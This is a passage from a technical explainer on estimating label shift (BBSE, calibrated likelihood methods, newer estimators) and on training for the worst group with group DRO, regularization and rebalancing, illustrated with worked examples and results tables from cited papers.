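The sum inside the logarithm is linear in the unknown q(y), and the logarithm of a linear function is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards. The sum of these logarithms over all inputs x_k is also concave, so all its peaks are equally high. Alexandari and colleagues gave this proof and noted that any standard convex optimizer can replace the rounds.

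### Why the likelihood method needs calibration

BBSE measures how the classifier behaves and corrects for it. The likelihood method instead takes the probabilities at face value. Consider again the classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients. If it outputs only two values, the correct ones are 0.9 for flagged patients and 0.1 for the others. When it flags 34% of new patients, the likelihood method gives these estimates:

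| Output if flagged | Output if not flagged | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 33.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 10% |

With correct probabilities, the estimate is the same as BBSE's. An overconfident classifier gives an estimate close to the raw count of flags, and an underconfident one exaggerates the shift. More unlabelled patients wouldn't fix either error.

Alexandari and colleagues therefore calibrate first. To remove the bias that ordinary temperature scaling can leave, their *bias-corrected temperature scaling* adds a constant b_y for each class:

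p(y|x) ∝ exp( z_y / T + b_y )

Here z_y is the logit of class y, and T is the same for all classes. T and the constants come from minimizing the log loss on held-out labelled examples. An alternative, *vector scaling*, also gives each class its own scale.

The experiments on CIFAR-10 used ten networks, 8,000 held-out labelled images and 8,000 unlabelled ones. The random shifts were severe, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points in a class's share. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated weights, in thousandths. BBSE and RLLS both use predicted probabilities here rather than predicted classes.

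| Calibration | Likelihood | BBSE | RLLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| Vector scaling | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.91 |

Calibration takes the likelihood method from clearly the worst to clearly the best and makes almost no difference to the others. The most common measure of calibration, which checks only the probability of the top class, falls only from 1.00 to 0.92 between the second and third rows, while the error of the likelihood method falls by a factor of about 30. Alexandari and colleagues found that log loss on held-out data was a better guide to which calibration would help.

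The advantage is smaller when the shift is mild. On CIFAR-100 with 10,000 unlabelled images, the likelihood method with bias correction had an error of 0.12 under a strong shift, compared with 0.24 for RLLS. Under a mild shift, RLLS was slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.073 compared with 0.088. Better weights also don't always improve predictions much. In the CIFAR-10 experiment above, correcting the classifier with the likelihood estimate raised accuracy by 5.3 points without calibration and by 5.8 points with bias correction.

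Bias correction made a larger difference on photographs of retinas, where the task is to grade damage from diabetes. Alexandari and colleagues reduced the share of images showing healthy retinas from 73% in the original data to 50%, and calibrated on 1,000 images. The likelihood method improved accuracy by 2.0 points without calibration, 2.3 with temperature scaling and 4.7 with bias correction.

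On the same dataset, accuracy depended heavily on the value used for the training prevalence p(y). With temperature scaling alone, using each class's share of the training labels lowered accuracy by 65 points, whereas using the average calibrated prediction, as Alexandari and colleagues recommend, gave the 2.3-point gain. When the two values differ, a method that uses the label share finds a shift even if there is none, because it treats the network's bias as a change in prevalence. Its repeated rounds can magnify this error. With bias correction, both choices gave the same result.

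### What the confusion matrix leaves out

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, asked why the likelihood method does better once its inputs are calibrated. They showed that it has the same structure as BBSE. Both methods replace each example with a summary, whose distribution within each class stays fixed under label shift, and then look for weights that reproduce the summary's distribution in deployment. BBSE in its basic form summarizes an X-ray by the predicted class, so it treats a patient with a 51% chance of pneumonia like one with a 99% chance. The likelihood method uses the full set of predicted probabilities.

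An invented example shows what this costs. Suppose the classifier with a 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate can mark its flags as certain or doubtful:

| Output | Ill patients | Healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Certain flag | 50% | 0.5% |
| Doubtful flag | 40% | 9.5% |
| No flag | 10% | 90% |

If the true prevalence is 1% and there are 1,000 unlabelled patients, an estimate from flags alone has a standard error of 1.2 points, so it is nearly useless. The best estimate from all three outputs has a standard error of 0.6 points, a reduction that would otherwise take four times as many patients. When hardly anyone is ill, a flag marked certain is strong evidence, and counting it together with doubtful flags mixes that evidence with false alarms. At a prevalence of 30%, the distinction barely matters, with standard errors of 1.9 and 1.8 points.

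The two methods also fit the weights differently: BBSE solves equations, while the likelihood method maximizes a likelihood. To separate the effect of this difference from the effect of losing information, Garg and colleagues gave the likelihood method the coarse summary. They replaced each prediction with the class proportions among held-out examples with the same predicted class, which is a crude form of calibration. With this input, the likelihood method performed about as well as BBSE on simulated data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. With finely calibrated probabilities, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower than BBSE's, depending on the shift, so its advantage comes from the information in the probabilities.

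They also proved that the estimate converges to the truth if the classifier is calibrated and its soft confusion matrix is invertible. Calibrated here means that among all inputs that receive the same full list of class probabilities, the classes occur in exactly those proportions. When calibration is imperfect, the bound on the error includes a term that shrinks like 1/√m as unlabelled data accumulate and a term proportional to the calibration error that doesn't shrink, as in the example where the estimate stayed at 33.7%.

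These results support using the likelihood method with bias-corrected calibration when there are enough held-out labels to calibrate well. BBSE or RLLS is safer when someone has only a classifier's decisions, or can't check its probabilities.

### Prevalence that keeps changing

Both approaches assume that all the unlabelled inputs come from one population. But in a clinic, prevalence may rise week by week through the winter. Lipton and colleagues mention estimating prevalence from a window of the most recent data. A longer window reduces random error but makes the estimate less current.

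For instance, suppose a clinic sees 200 patients a week, its classifier has the familiar 90% sensitivity and 10% false-positive rate, and prevalence is around 30% and rising by one point a week. These are the errors in the estimate for the latest week, in percentage points:

| Window | Random error | Lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 4 weeks | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
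| 12 weeks | 1.2 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

A window of about four weeks is best here. The best length depends on how fast prevalence is changing, which the clinic doesn't know in advance. If prevalence were stable, the longest window would be best. The clinic doesn't need to measure the error rates again each week. If it already uses a classifier trained on separate, older data, it can use all the recent labelled examples to measure those error rates.

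### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has kept the same two foundations and tried to make them more dependable. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, studied what happens if some of the new inputs belong to none of the known classes, such as X-rays of the wrong body part. If a fraction ε of the inputs is of this kind and the classifier's probabilities are otherwise correct, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

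constant · ‖q̂ − q‖₁² ≤ ε + [ k · log(m/k) + ξ ] / m

where ‖q̂ − q‖₁ is the total absolute error in the estimated prevalences of the legitimate classes. The bound holds whatever the stray inputs look like. According to Lecestre, the only earlier guarantee of robustness under label shift covered one specific type of contamination.

The bound can't be used to calculate the error because its constant is unspecified, but it shows roughly when contamination starts to matter. With ten classes and 10,000 inputs, the second term is about 0.007, so up to a few dozen stray images should add little error. The effect can be much smaller than the bound. If 1% of the images in the earlier two-class example were strays and the classifier flagged all of them, the estimate would rise only from 30% to 30.8%.

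With many classes, the confusion matrix itself becomes hard to measure. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, addresses this by sharing information among similar classes. The method connects classes whose names have similar representations in CLIP, a model that links images and text. It then treats both the prevalences and the confusion matrix as uncertain and favors solutions in which connected classes have similar values. For the prevalences, the penalty is proportional to

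Σ W_ij · (θ_i − θ_j)²

where the sum runs over pairs of classes, W_ij is the similarity of classes i and j, and θ_i is the logarithm of the prevalence of class i, measured relative to the average logarithm. The result is a range of plausible prevalences instead of a single number. The smoothing assumption is debatable, since buses don't necessarily become more common when cars do, but Kimura proves that the bias from a wrong similarity graph shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total number of examples.

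Kimura tested the method with 5,000 held-out labelled images and 10,000 unlabelled ones. On CIFAR-100, this leaves only 50 labelled images to estimate each column of 100 error rates. "Error" in the table is the total absolute error of the prevalences, and "accuracy" is the classifier's accuracy after correction.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
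|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSE | 0.112 | 78.1% | 1.62 | 69.0% |
| EM | 0.194 | 73.2% | 2.10 | 63.2% |
| RLLS | 0.072 | 80.3% | 0.92 | 71.2% |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.052 | 81.2% | 0.71 | 73.4% |
| Graph smoothing | 0.025 | 84.4% | 0.22 | 78.3% |

Something is wrong with the baselines that make the improvement look impressive. The total absolute difference between two sets of prevalences that each sum to one can't exceed 2, so EM can't have an error of 2.10. EM and maximum likelihood also optimize the same concave function, so they should agree if they receive the same calibrated probabilities and run to convergence. Smoothing plausibly helps with 100 classes and few labels, but these numbers don't show how much.

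*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) introduces LEIP, a method designed to depend less on calibration. LEIP first counts the predicted classes of the inputs on which the classifier is most confident. It then goes through the remaining inputs from most to least confident, corrects each prediction using the prevalence counted so far, and adds the corrected class to the count. A final pass corrects all the predictions using the completed count. Since LEIP uses only the top class after each correction, the exact probabilities matter less. Zhang and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, across several kinds of calibration and sizes of shift.

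Both datasets suit the method, because good classifiers make few mistakes on them. When inputs are ambiguous, counting each input's most probable class gives a biased estimate. In the two-class example, the correction from 50% to around 30% isn't large enough to change any patient's more probable class. LEIP would therefore estimate that 34% of the patients are ill, the same as a simple count, even with perfectly calibrated probabilities and unlimited data.

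## Training for the worst group

All of these estimates require inputs from the deployment population. A company that is still building a classifier may have none, because it doesn't yet know which hospitals will use it or how old their patients will be. It can still try to train a classifier that does tolerably well on every mix of groups, instead of correcting for one particular mix.

There are infinitely many mixes, but checking the groups one by one is enough. A fixed classifier's average loss is the average of its group losses R_g, weighted by the group shares q(g). As with accuracy on CelebA, the worst possible mix is therefore one made up entirely of the worst group:

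max_q Σ_g q(g) · R_g = max_g R_g

where the left side is the maximum over all possible mixes and the right side is the maximum over groups. Guarding against every mix is the same as minimizing the largest group loss. As before, each group must keep its own distribution.

### Group DRO step by step

Minimizing the worst loss over a chosen set of populations is called *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO). In *group DRO*, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, the set contains every mixture of some named groups. The method needs group labels for the training examples but not for inputs in deployment.

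The simplest approach would be to find the group with the largest loss at each step and train on that group alone. An earlier algorithm worked roughly like this, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm gives every group a weight and changes the weights gradually:

1. Give all groups the same weight.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η · loss), where η is a step size and the loss is the group's current average.
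3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one.
4. Change the model's parameters to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.
5. Go back to step 2.

Here is one round of steps 2 and 3 for four groups, with η = 0.5:

| Group | Old weight | Loss | e^(0.5 · loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.82 | 0.34 |
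| D | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.21 |

If the losses never changed, group C would have 94% of the weight after ten rounds. But the model is also learning, now mostly from group C. As C's loss falls, the weight moves to whichever group then has the highest loss. If training converges, the groups that still have significant weight have equal losses, and easier groups have almost no weight.

The algorithm uses small random batches instead of the whole training set. For convex losses, whose graphs are shaped like a bowl, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the distance from the best worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. A pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training, though group DRO may need more passes. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations,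 Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO usually corrected models more strongly than retraining only their last layer, but it took longer to converge.

### The role of regularization

Sagawa and colleagues first fine-tuned pretrained networks to convergence with the usual settings. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without group DRO. They then tried an L2 penalty that was 1,000 times the usual strength on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds. In a third experiment, they stopped training early, after one pass through the data for images and three for text. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

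| Dataset and setting | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, usual | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, stopped early | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| Waterbirds, usual | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
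| Waterbirds, stopped early | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| MultiNLI, usual | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, stopped early | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, the networks fit nearly every training example. Every group's training loss, including the largest, is then close to zero, so group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. The effect of importance weights fades in large networks for a similar reason.

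A regularized network can't fit every training example, so higher accuracy on some groups means lower accuracy on others. Ordinary training lowers accuracy on the rare group, which contributes little to the average loss, so regularization alone reduces worst-group accuracy. Group DRO lowers accuracy somewhat on the common groups instead. Regularization also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so high accuracy on the rare group's training examples carries over to new ones. Waterbirds is a partial exception, because group DRO already helped there under the usual settings. On MultiNLI, stronger L2 penalties didn't help BERT, and only early stopping worked.

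### Small groups and fixed weights

Even with a strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term for group size and minimized

max_g [ R_g + C / √n_g ]

where R_g is now the loss on the training examples, n_g is the number of those examples in group g, and C is a setting to tune. With C = 2, the best value for the worst group on their validation data, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The model therefore has to fit the waterbirds on land more closely. In ordinary training, the extra terms would only add a constant to the average and change nothing.

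The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

A simpler method is to draw training examples equally often from every group, which amounts to using fixed weights. Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods after a wider search over settings. Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy:

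| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Sampling the groups equally achieves most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy on the two image datasets but fails on MultiNLI, apparently because it overemphasizes the rare group at the expense of the others. Equal weights suit groups that are equally hard to learn, and the MultiNLI groups may differ in difficulty.

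Better fixed weights might seem to be the answer. If the loss is convex, some set of weights does reproduce the worst-case solution, although finding it means solving the worst-case problem first. Without convexity, there may be no such weights. Suppose there are two groups and only three possible models, with these losses:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in group 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
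| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Specialist in group 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose one classifier has a loss of 0 on group 1 and 1 on group 2, a second has the reverse, and a third has a loss of 0.6 on both. The third has the lowest worst-group loss. If group 1 has weight w and group 2 has weight 1 − w, the three weighted average losses are 1 − w, w and 0.6. Either w or 1 − w is at most 0.5, so one of the first two classifiers always has a lower weighted average loss than the third. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar counterexample with a single continuous parameter.

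Group DRO is still hard to beat on the image benchmarks. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared it with ten other methods for rare groups in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.0% for the best method for clean data on each dataset. It was further behind on CivilComments, with 69.0% against 72.9%.

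### The cost in average accuracy

Group DRO's average accuracy is 1.4 to 3.5 points below that of ordinary training in the comparison above. It is therefore the less accurate method if the group mix never changes, but it becomes the more accurate one if the mix shifts far enough towards the worst group.

Suppose a share t of the deployment population comes from the group where ordinary training does worst, and the rest has the same mix of groups as the training data. On CelebA, ordinary training then has an accuracy of 94.9 − 47.1t percent, and group DRO has at least 92.9 − 4.0t percent. The two are equal when t is about 5%. The same calculation gives about 11% for both Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Below these shares, ordinary training may have the better average, but its errors are still concentrated in one group. Whether a hospital should accept that is partly an ethical question.

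The tradeoff can also be worse than on these benchmarks. The reproducibility study found that, on one artificial task, group DRO raised accuracy in the rare groups from almost zero to about 50%, but lowered accuracy and confidence in the common groups.

### Implausible worst cases

Most hair-colour classifiers are unlikely to be used on a population made up entirely of blond men, so critics can reasonably ask why anyone should give up accuracy to prepare for one.

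Group DRO considers far fewer possible populations than earlier methods, which allowed any reweighting of individual examples within some distance of the training distribution. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved that minimizing the worst-case error over all these reweightings leads back to the classifier that is best for the training distribution, unless the worst-case error reaches 100%. This happens because the worst reweighting gives more weight to the examples that a classifier gets wrong. If every example may count up to double, a 5% error rate becomes 10% and an 8% error rate becomes 16%, so the classifier that was better before is still better. Hu and colleagues concluded that a useful set of populations needs some structure, such as fixed groups.

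The set can also be narrower than all mixes. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) wanted a language model to do well on many mixtures of topics, such as politics and food. Guarding against arbitrary sets of sentences could mean preparing for a text made up of nothing but invalid sentences, so it considered topic mixes instead and limited how far they could stray from the training mix. A limit of this kind is

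q(g) ≤ p(g) / α

With α = 0.5, no group's share can more than double. The ordinary CelebA model described earlier was right on 40.3% of blond men. Its worst accuracy over mixes depends heavily on α:

| Limit on each group's share | Largest share of blond men | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.9% | 95.9% |
| Up to 2 times | 1.7% | 92.7% |
| Up to 10 times | 8.5% | 82.6% |
| None | 100% | 40.3% |

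Doubling hardly matters for a group this small, so a tight limit removes most of the protection for blond men. When something is known about the deployment population, it is better to use that knowledge. A hospital that expects 20% to 40% of its patients to be over 70 only has to consider mixes in that range, and for a fixed classifier the worst mix is always at one end of it. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) builds such prior information into its set of populations.

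Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, avoid choosing the size of the set. They combine the predictions of several fixed models and look for the best weight for each model. The user chooses a target loss τ that is acceptable on the reference population. The *fragility* of a combination is then the smallest number κ for which

R_q ≤ τ + κ · D(q, p)

holds for every class mix q. Here p is the reference mix, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are the same. The method picks the combination with the lowest fragility, so loss may rise as the population changes, but it should rise slowly.

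Suppose the reference population is 90% class A and 10% class B, with losses of 0.1 on A and 0.7 on B. The average loss is 0.16. With a target of 0.2, the fragility is about 0.54. The loss reaches the limit when class B makes up 25% of the population, where both are 0.25. If everyone belongs to class B, the limit is 1.45 but the loss is only 0.7. A moderate shift therefore determines the fragility here, rather than the most extreme one.

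Cetinkaya and colleagues combined eight language models and tested them on four text tasks. For SST-5 (sentiment in film reviews) and TREC (question types), the table gives accuracy on a test set containing only the hardest class. For CivilComments it gives worst-group accuracy, and for HuffPost (news headlines) it gives accuracy in the worst year.

| Task | Ordinary objective | Group DRO | Lowest fragility |
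|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 28.3% | 32.5% | 36.3% |
| TREC | 67.1% | 69.9% | 72.0% |
| CivilComments | 56.8% | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| HuffPost | 76.8% | 75.6% | 77.2% |

The first two results are surprising because a method that minimizes the largest class loss should be hard to beat on the hardest class. If group DRO had solved its problem exactly, no other combination could have had a lower largest loss on the same training data. The difference may come from imperfect optimization or from the gap between loss and accuracy. All methods here chose only eight weights, so the comparison provides little evidence about training a whole network.

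The target loss also needs tuning. On SST-5, raising it to about 0.9 improved accuracy on the hardest class but reduced accuracy when there was no shift. Still, a target loss is easier to judge than the size of a set of hypothetical populations, because the user can compare it with the loss on existing data.

### Noisy groups and wrong labels

A group can have a high loss because its labels are partly random, and more training can't fix that. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows how such a group can determine the result of training for the worst group. In the paper's example, the label is always 0.1 in one group, while in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model can predict only 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

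| Prediction | Loss, constant group | Loss, random group | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the largest loss selects 0.6, which is slightly better for the random group and much worse for the constant one. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimizing the largest *regret* instead, which selects 0.3. A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that any available model achieves in that group.

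Minimizing the largest regret can favor the worse model. In an example from Agarwal and Zhang, the best available losses are 0 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 2, from two different models. A model with losses of 0.5 and 0.9 has a regret of 0.5 in both groups. Another model, with losses of just over 0.5 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 2, is clearly the more sensible choice, but its largest regret is slightly higher. Regret is also hard to estimate for small groups. A large network can memorize 56 waterbirds on land and reach a loss of zero. If zero is used as the best loss for that group, regret equals loss and the original problem remains. According to the 2023 paper on multi-source adaptation, minimizing regret in its setting is also NP-hard under general restrictions on the mix, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently.

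Wrong labels do more damage than unavoidable randomness, because a model that fits them learns something false. Jo and colleagues flipped a random share of the training labels and measured worst-group accuracy for group DRO and for POTER, their own method:

| Labels flipped | Waterbirds, group DRO | Waterbirds, POTER | CelebA, group DRO | CelebA, POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 90.9% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
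| 10% | 72.9% | 89.4% | 66.9% | 87.6% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 87.9% | 59.5% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 85.3% | 54.8% | 78.2% |

The group sizes may explain why mislabelling even 10% of examples can be so harmful. If someone defines the groups by the flawed labels, about 350 mislabelled landbirds on land join the group "waterbirds on land", which keeps about 50 of its 56 real members. Seven out of eight examples in the group that needs the most attention would be mislabelled.

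POTER weights training images by their similarity to rare-group images, not by their loss. It takes these reference images from a small validation set with correct class and group labels. It then uses *optimal transport*, which finds how to turn one collection of points into another with the least total movement, to measure how well each training image fits the reference images of its labelled class. Images that fit poorly get low weights. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" doesn't look like a waterbird on land, so it has little influence. The method depends on the validation set being correct and covering the rare groups, but relying on that set is a considerable advantage when the training labels are bad.

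*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) presents a more optimistic case for using the loss. It argues that mislabelled examples have erratic losses during training, while examples from rare groups have consistently high losses, so wrong labels are unlikely to dominate for long. With 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped, giving more weight to high-loss examples worked better than giving more weight to random ones. But this experiment didn't measure accuracy on rare groups, so Jo and colleagues' results are the better guide here. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) proves that an efficient algorithm can learn a single neuron for the worst group even when an adversary corrupts labels, with an error limited by how well the best neuron fits the corrupted data. The proof doesn't give a comparable guarantee for a whole network.

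Another approach is to discard suspicious examples first. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) does this for models that predict how long patients will live. When the loss is a simple sum over patients, the method drops the share ε with the highest losses, then minimizes the average loss of the worst share α of the rest. It needs no group labels. The usual loss for survival models isn't such a sum, because it compares patients with one another. For that loss, the method instead adjusts the patients' weights step by step, with the same exponential updates as group DRO.

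The simulated training data had 90% of patients from one group, 8% from another and 2% outliers. Performance was measured by the *C-index*, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order, so 0.5 is chance. The standard model scored about 0.55 on its worst group. Focusing on the worst 10% without trimming gave unstable results, but trimming 5% first gave about 0.70.

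On breast cancer data with artificial outliers, the worst-group C-index of a linear model rose from 0.50 with standard training to 0.57 without trimming and 0.61 with it. On a second dataset, it rose only from 0.62 to 0.63, well within the variation between runs, and the predicted survival probabilities became less accurate.

Trimming is risky for groups smaller than the trimmed share. The rare group in the simulation was larger than that share, but blond men make up only 0.9% of CelebA's training set. A method that drops the 5% of examples with the highest losses could drop most of the blond men the model misclassifies.

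### Groups that nobody has named

Group DRO protects only the groups defined in advance. If a hospital defines groups by age but the classifier fails on patients with pacemakers, the largest loss over the age groups may not reveal that failure.

The list of groups doesn't have to be perfect, though. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment using "wearing lipstick" instead of the label for sex. They also added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which together with lipstick and hair colour made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. This was a fairly easy test, because wearing lipstick is closely correlated with sex in these photographs.

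Clustering can replace the list altogether. Kim and colleagues did this with TabPFN, a model that classifies a new row of a table by comparing it with labelled rows and giving more attention to some than to others. They used the model's internal representations to cluster the training examples within each class, then applied group DRO to the clusters. They retrained only the part of the model that adjusts its attention to the labelled rows, which has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the total.

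Retraining with a worst-group objective raised average worst-group accuracy across five datasets from 47.9% to 72.6%. Retraining the same parameters with the ordinary objective gave 47.3%, so the gain came from the change of objective. In a simulation, the share of a typical rare-group row's attention that went to labelled rows from its own group rose from 23% to 56%.

The gains were smaller on census data, where the task is to predict income. Average worst-group accuracy within three states rose from 66.8% to 71.1%, but in Massachusetts it fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. The original model's worst group in Massachusetts was only six points below its average over groups, compared with 18 points in Arizona, so there was less to gain. The clusters also may not match the groups used for evaluation, so group DRO can lower the largest loss over clusters while the model gets worse on one of those groups.

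## Rebalancing the training groups

Group DRO adjusts the group weights throughout training. A simpler method is to set the group proportions once, so that the attribute no longer predicts the class. Whether this works depends on why the network relied on the attribute.

### Why a network relies on the attribute

Larger networks can rely more on a spurious correlation. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, with weights that made all groups count equally, in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, a follow-up to the work on group DRO. The narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had error rates above 60% on their worst group, although their average error was lower than the narrowest network's.

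The explanation they propose is that networks prefer to memorize as few examples as possible. In their simulation, the attribute matches the class in 2,700 of 3,000 training examples. The attribute is easy to detect, while the core features are so noisy that a rule using only them would get about 16% of examples wrong. A large network can fit all the training data with either rule if it memorizes the exceptions. The approximate number of exceptions depends on the mix:

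| Training set | Exceptions to the attribute rule | Exceptions to the core rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 matching, 300 not | 300 | 480 |
| 1,500 matching, 1,500 not | 1,500 | 480 |
| 300 matching, 300 not | 300 | 95 |

The attribute rule needs less memorization only in the first row. In a linear version of the model, Sagawa and colleagues proved bounds on the squared length of the parameter vector w that each rule requires:

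attribute rule: ‖w‖² ≤ c₁ + c₂ · n_min

core rule: ‖w‖² ≥ c₃ · n

Here n_min is the number of examples whose attribute doesn't match, n is the total number of examples, and the c's are constants. Training without regularization tends towards the shortest parameter vector that fits the data, so it favors the attribute when n_min is small enough. Counting each of the 300 exceptions nine times wouldn't help, because the model would still have only 300 different examples to memorize. Discarding 2,400 of the matching examples does help, as the last row shows.

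*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this memorization to a small subset of the network's neurons.

Networks can rely on the attribute even when the core features predict the label perfectly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, identified two reasons, one of which is geometric. A large group usually contains more examples near the class boundary than a small one, so separating its classes takes larger parameters. Using the attribute can reduce the parameter size needed for the large group by more than it increases the size needed for the small one.

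The other reason is statistical: the classifier comes to rely on the attribute early in training, and gradient descent can take a very long time to undo this. If all parameters start at zero, every example initially has the same influence. An attribute that matches the class 95% of the time then gets a net push of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, compared with 1 for an equally strong feature that always matches.

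### Discarding or reweighting examples

Subsampling keeps the whole smallest group and randomly picks the same number of examples from each of the others. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. Reweighting, such as the equal sampling described earlier, keeps all the data. Both methods need a group label for every training example, though versions that balance only the classes don't.

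A large network trained on CelebA with 97% of the data discarded had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network that Sagawa and colleagues trained with reweighting on all the data. The average errors were almost the same. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for maximum-margin classifiers when extreme inputs are fairly common. A larger group contains more extreme inputs, which can push the boundary towards the smaller group, and equal group sizes remove this advantage.

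Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these methods with group DRO in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 combinations of settings per method and dataset and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test sets.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
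| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Classes reweighted | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Classes subsampled | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Groups reweighted | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Groups subsampled | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Balancing the groups does about as well as group DRO on three of the four datasets. Ordinary training also looks much better here than in earlier experiments, where it got about 47% on CelebA. The difference probably comes from choosing the regularization and stopping time based on performance on the worst group.

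Group DRO is clearly better on MultiNLI. Only 7% of its training pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn much more than the negation shortcut. Making the groups equal in size would raise that share to 50%, and doing so by subsampling would also discard 96% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this does more harm than the shortcut.

Reweighting the classes helps on CelebA because the worst group, blond men, belongs to the rarer class. Weighting the classes equally raises blond men's share from 0.9% to 2.9%, although men remain just as rare among blond people. Subsampling the classes, however, can discard examples of a rare group within the common class. In Waterbirds, it would keep about 56 of the 184 images of landbirds on water.

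Subsampling groups is also faster and depends less on strong regularization. A pass through the data took 5 minutes with subsampling, compared with 33 for group reweighting and 39 for group DRO. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization, group subsampling lost 1.5 points of worst-group accuracy on average, while group reweighting lost 12 and group DRO lost 10.3. They recommend trying subsampling first.

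### Retraining only the last layer
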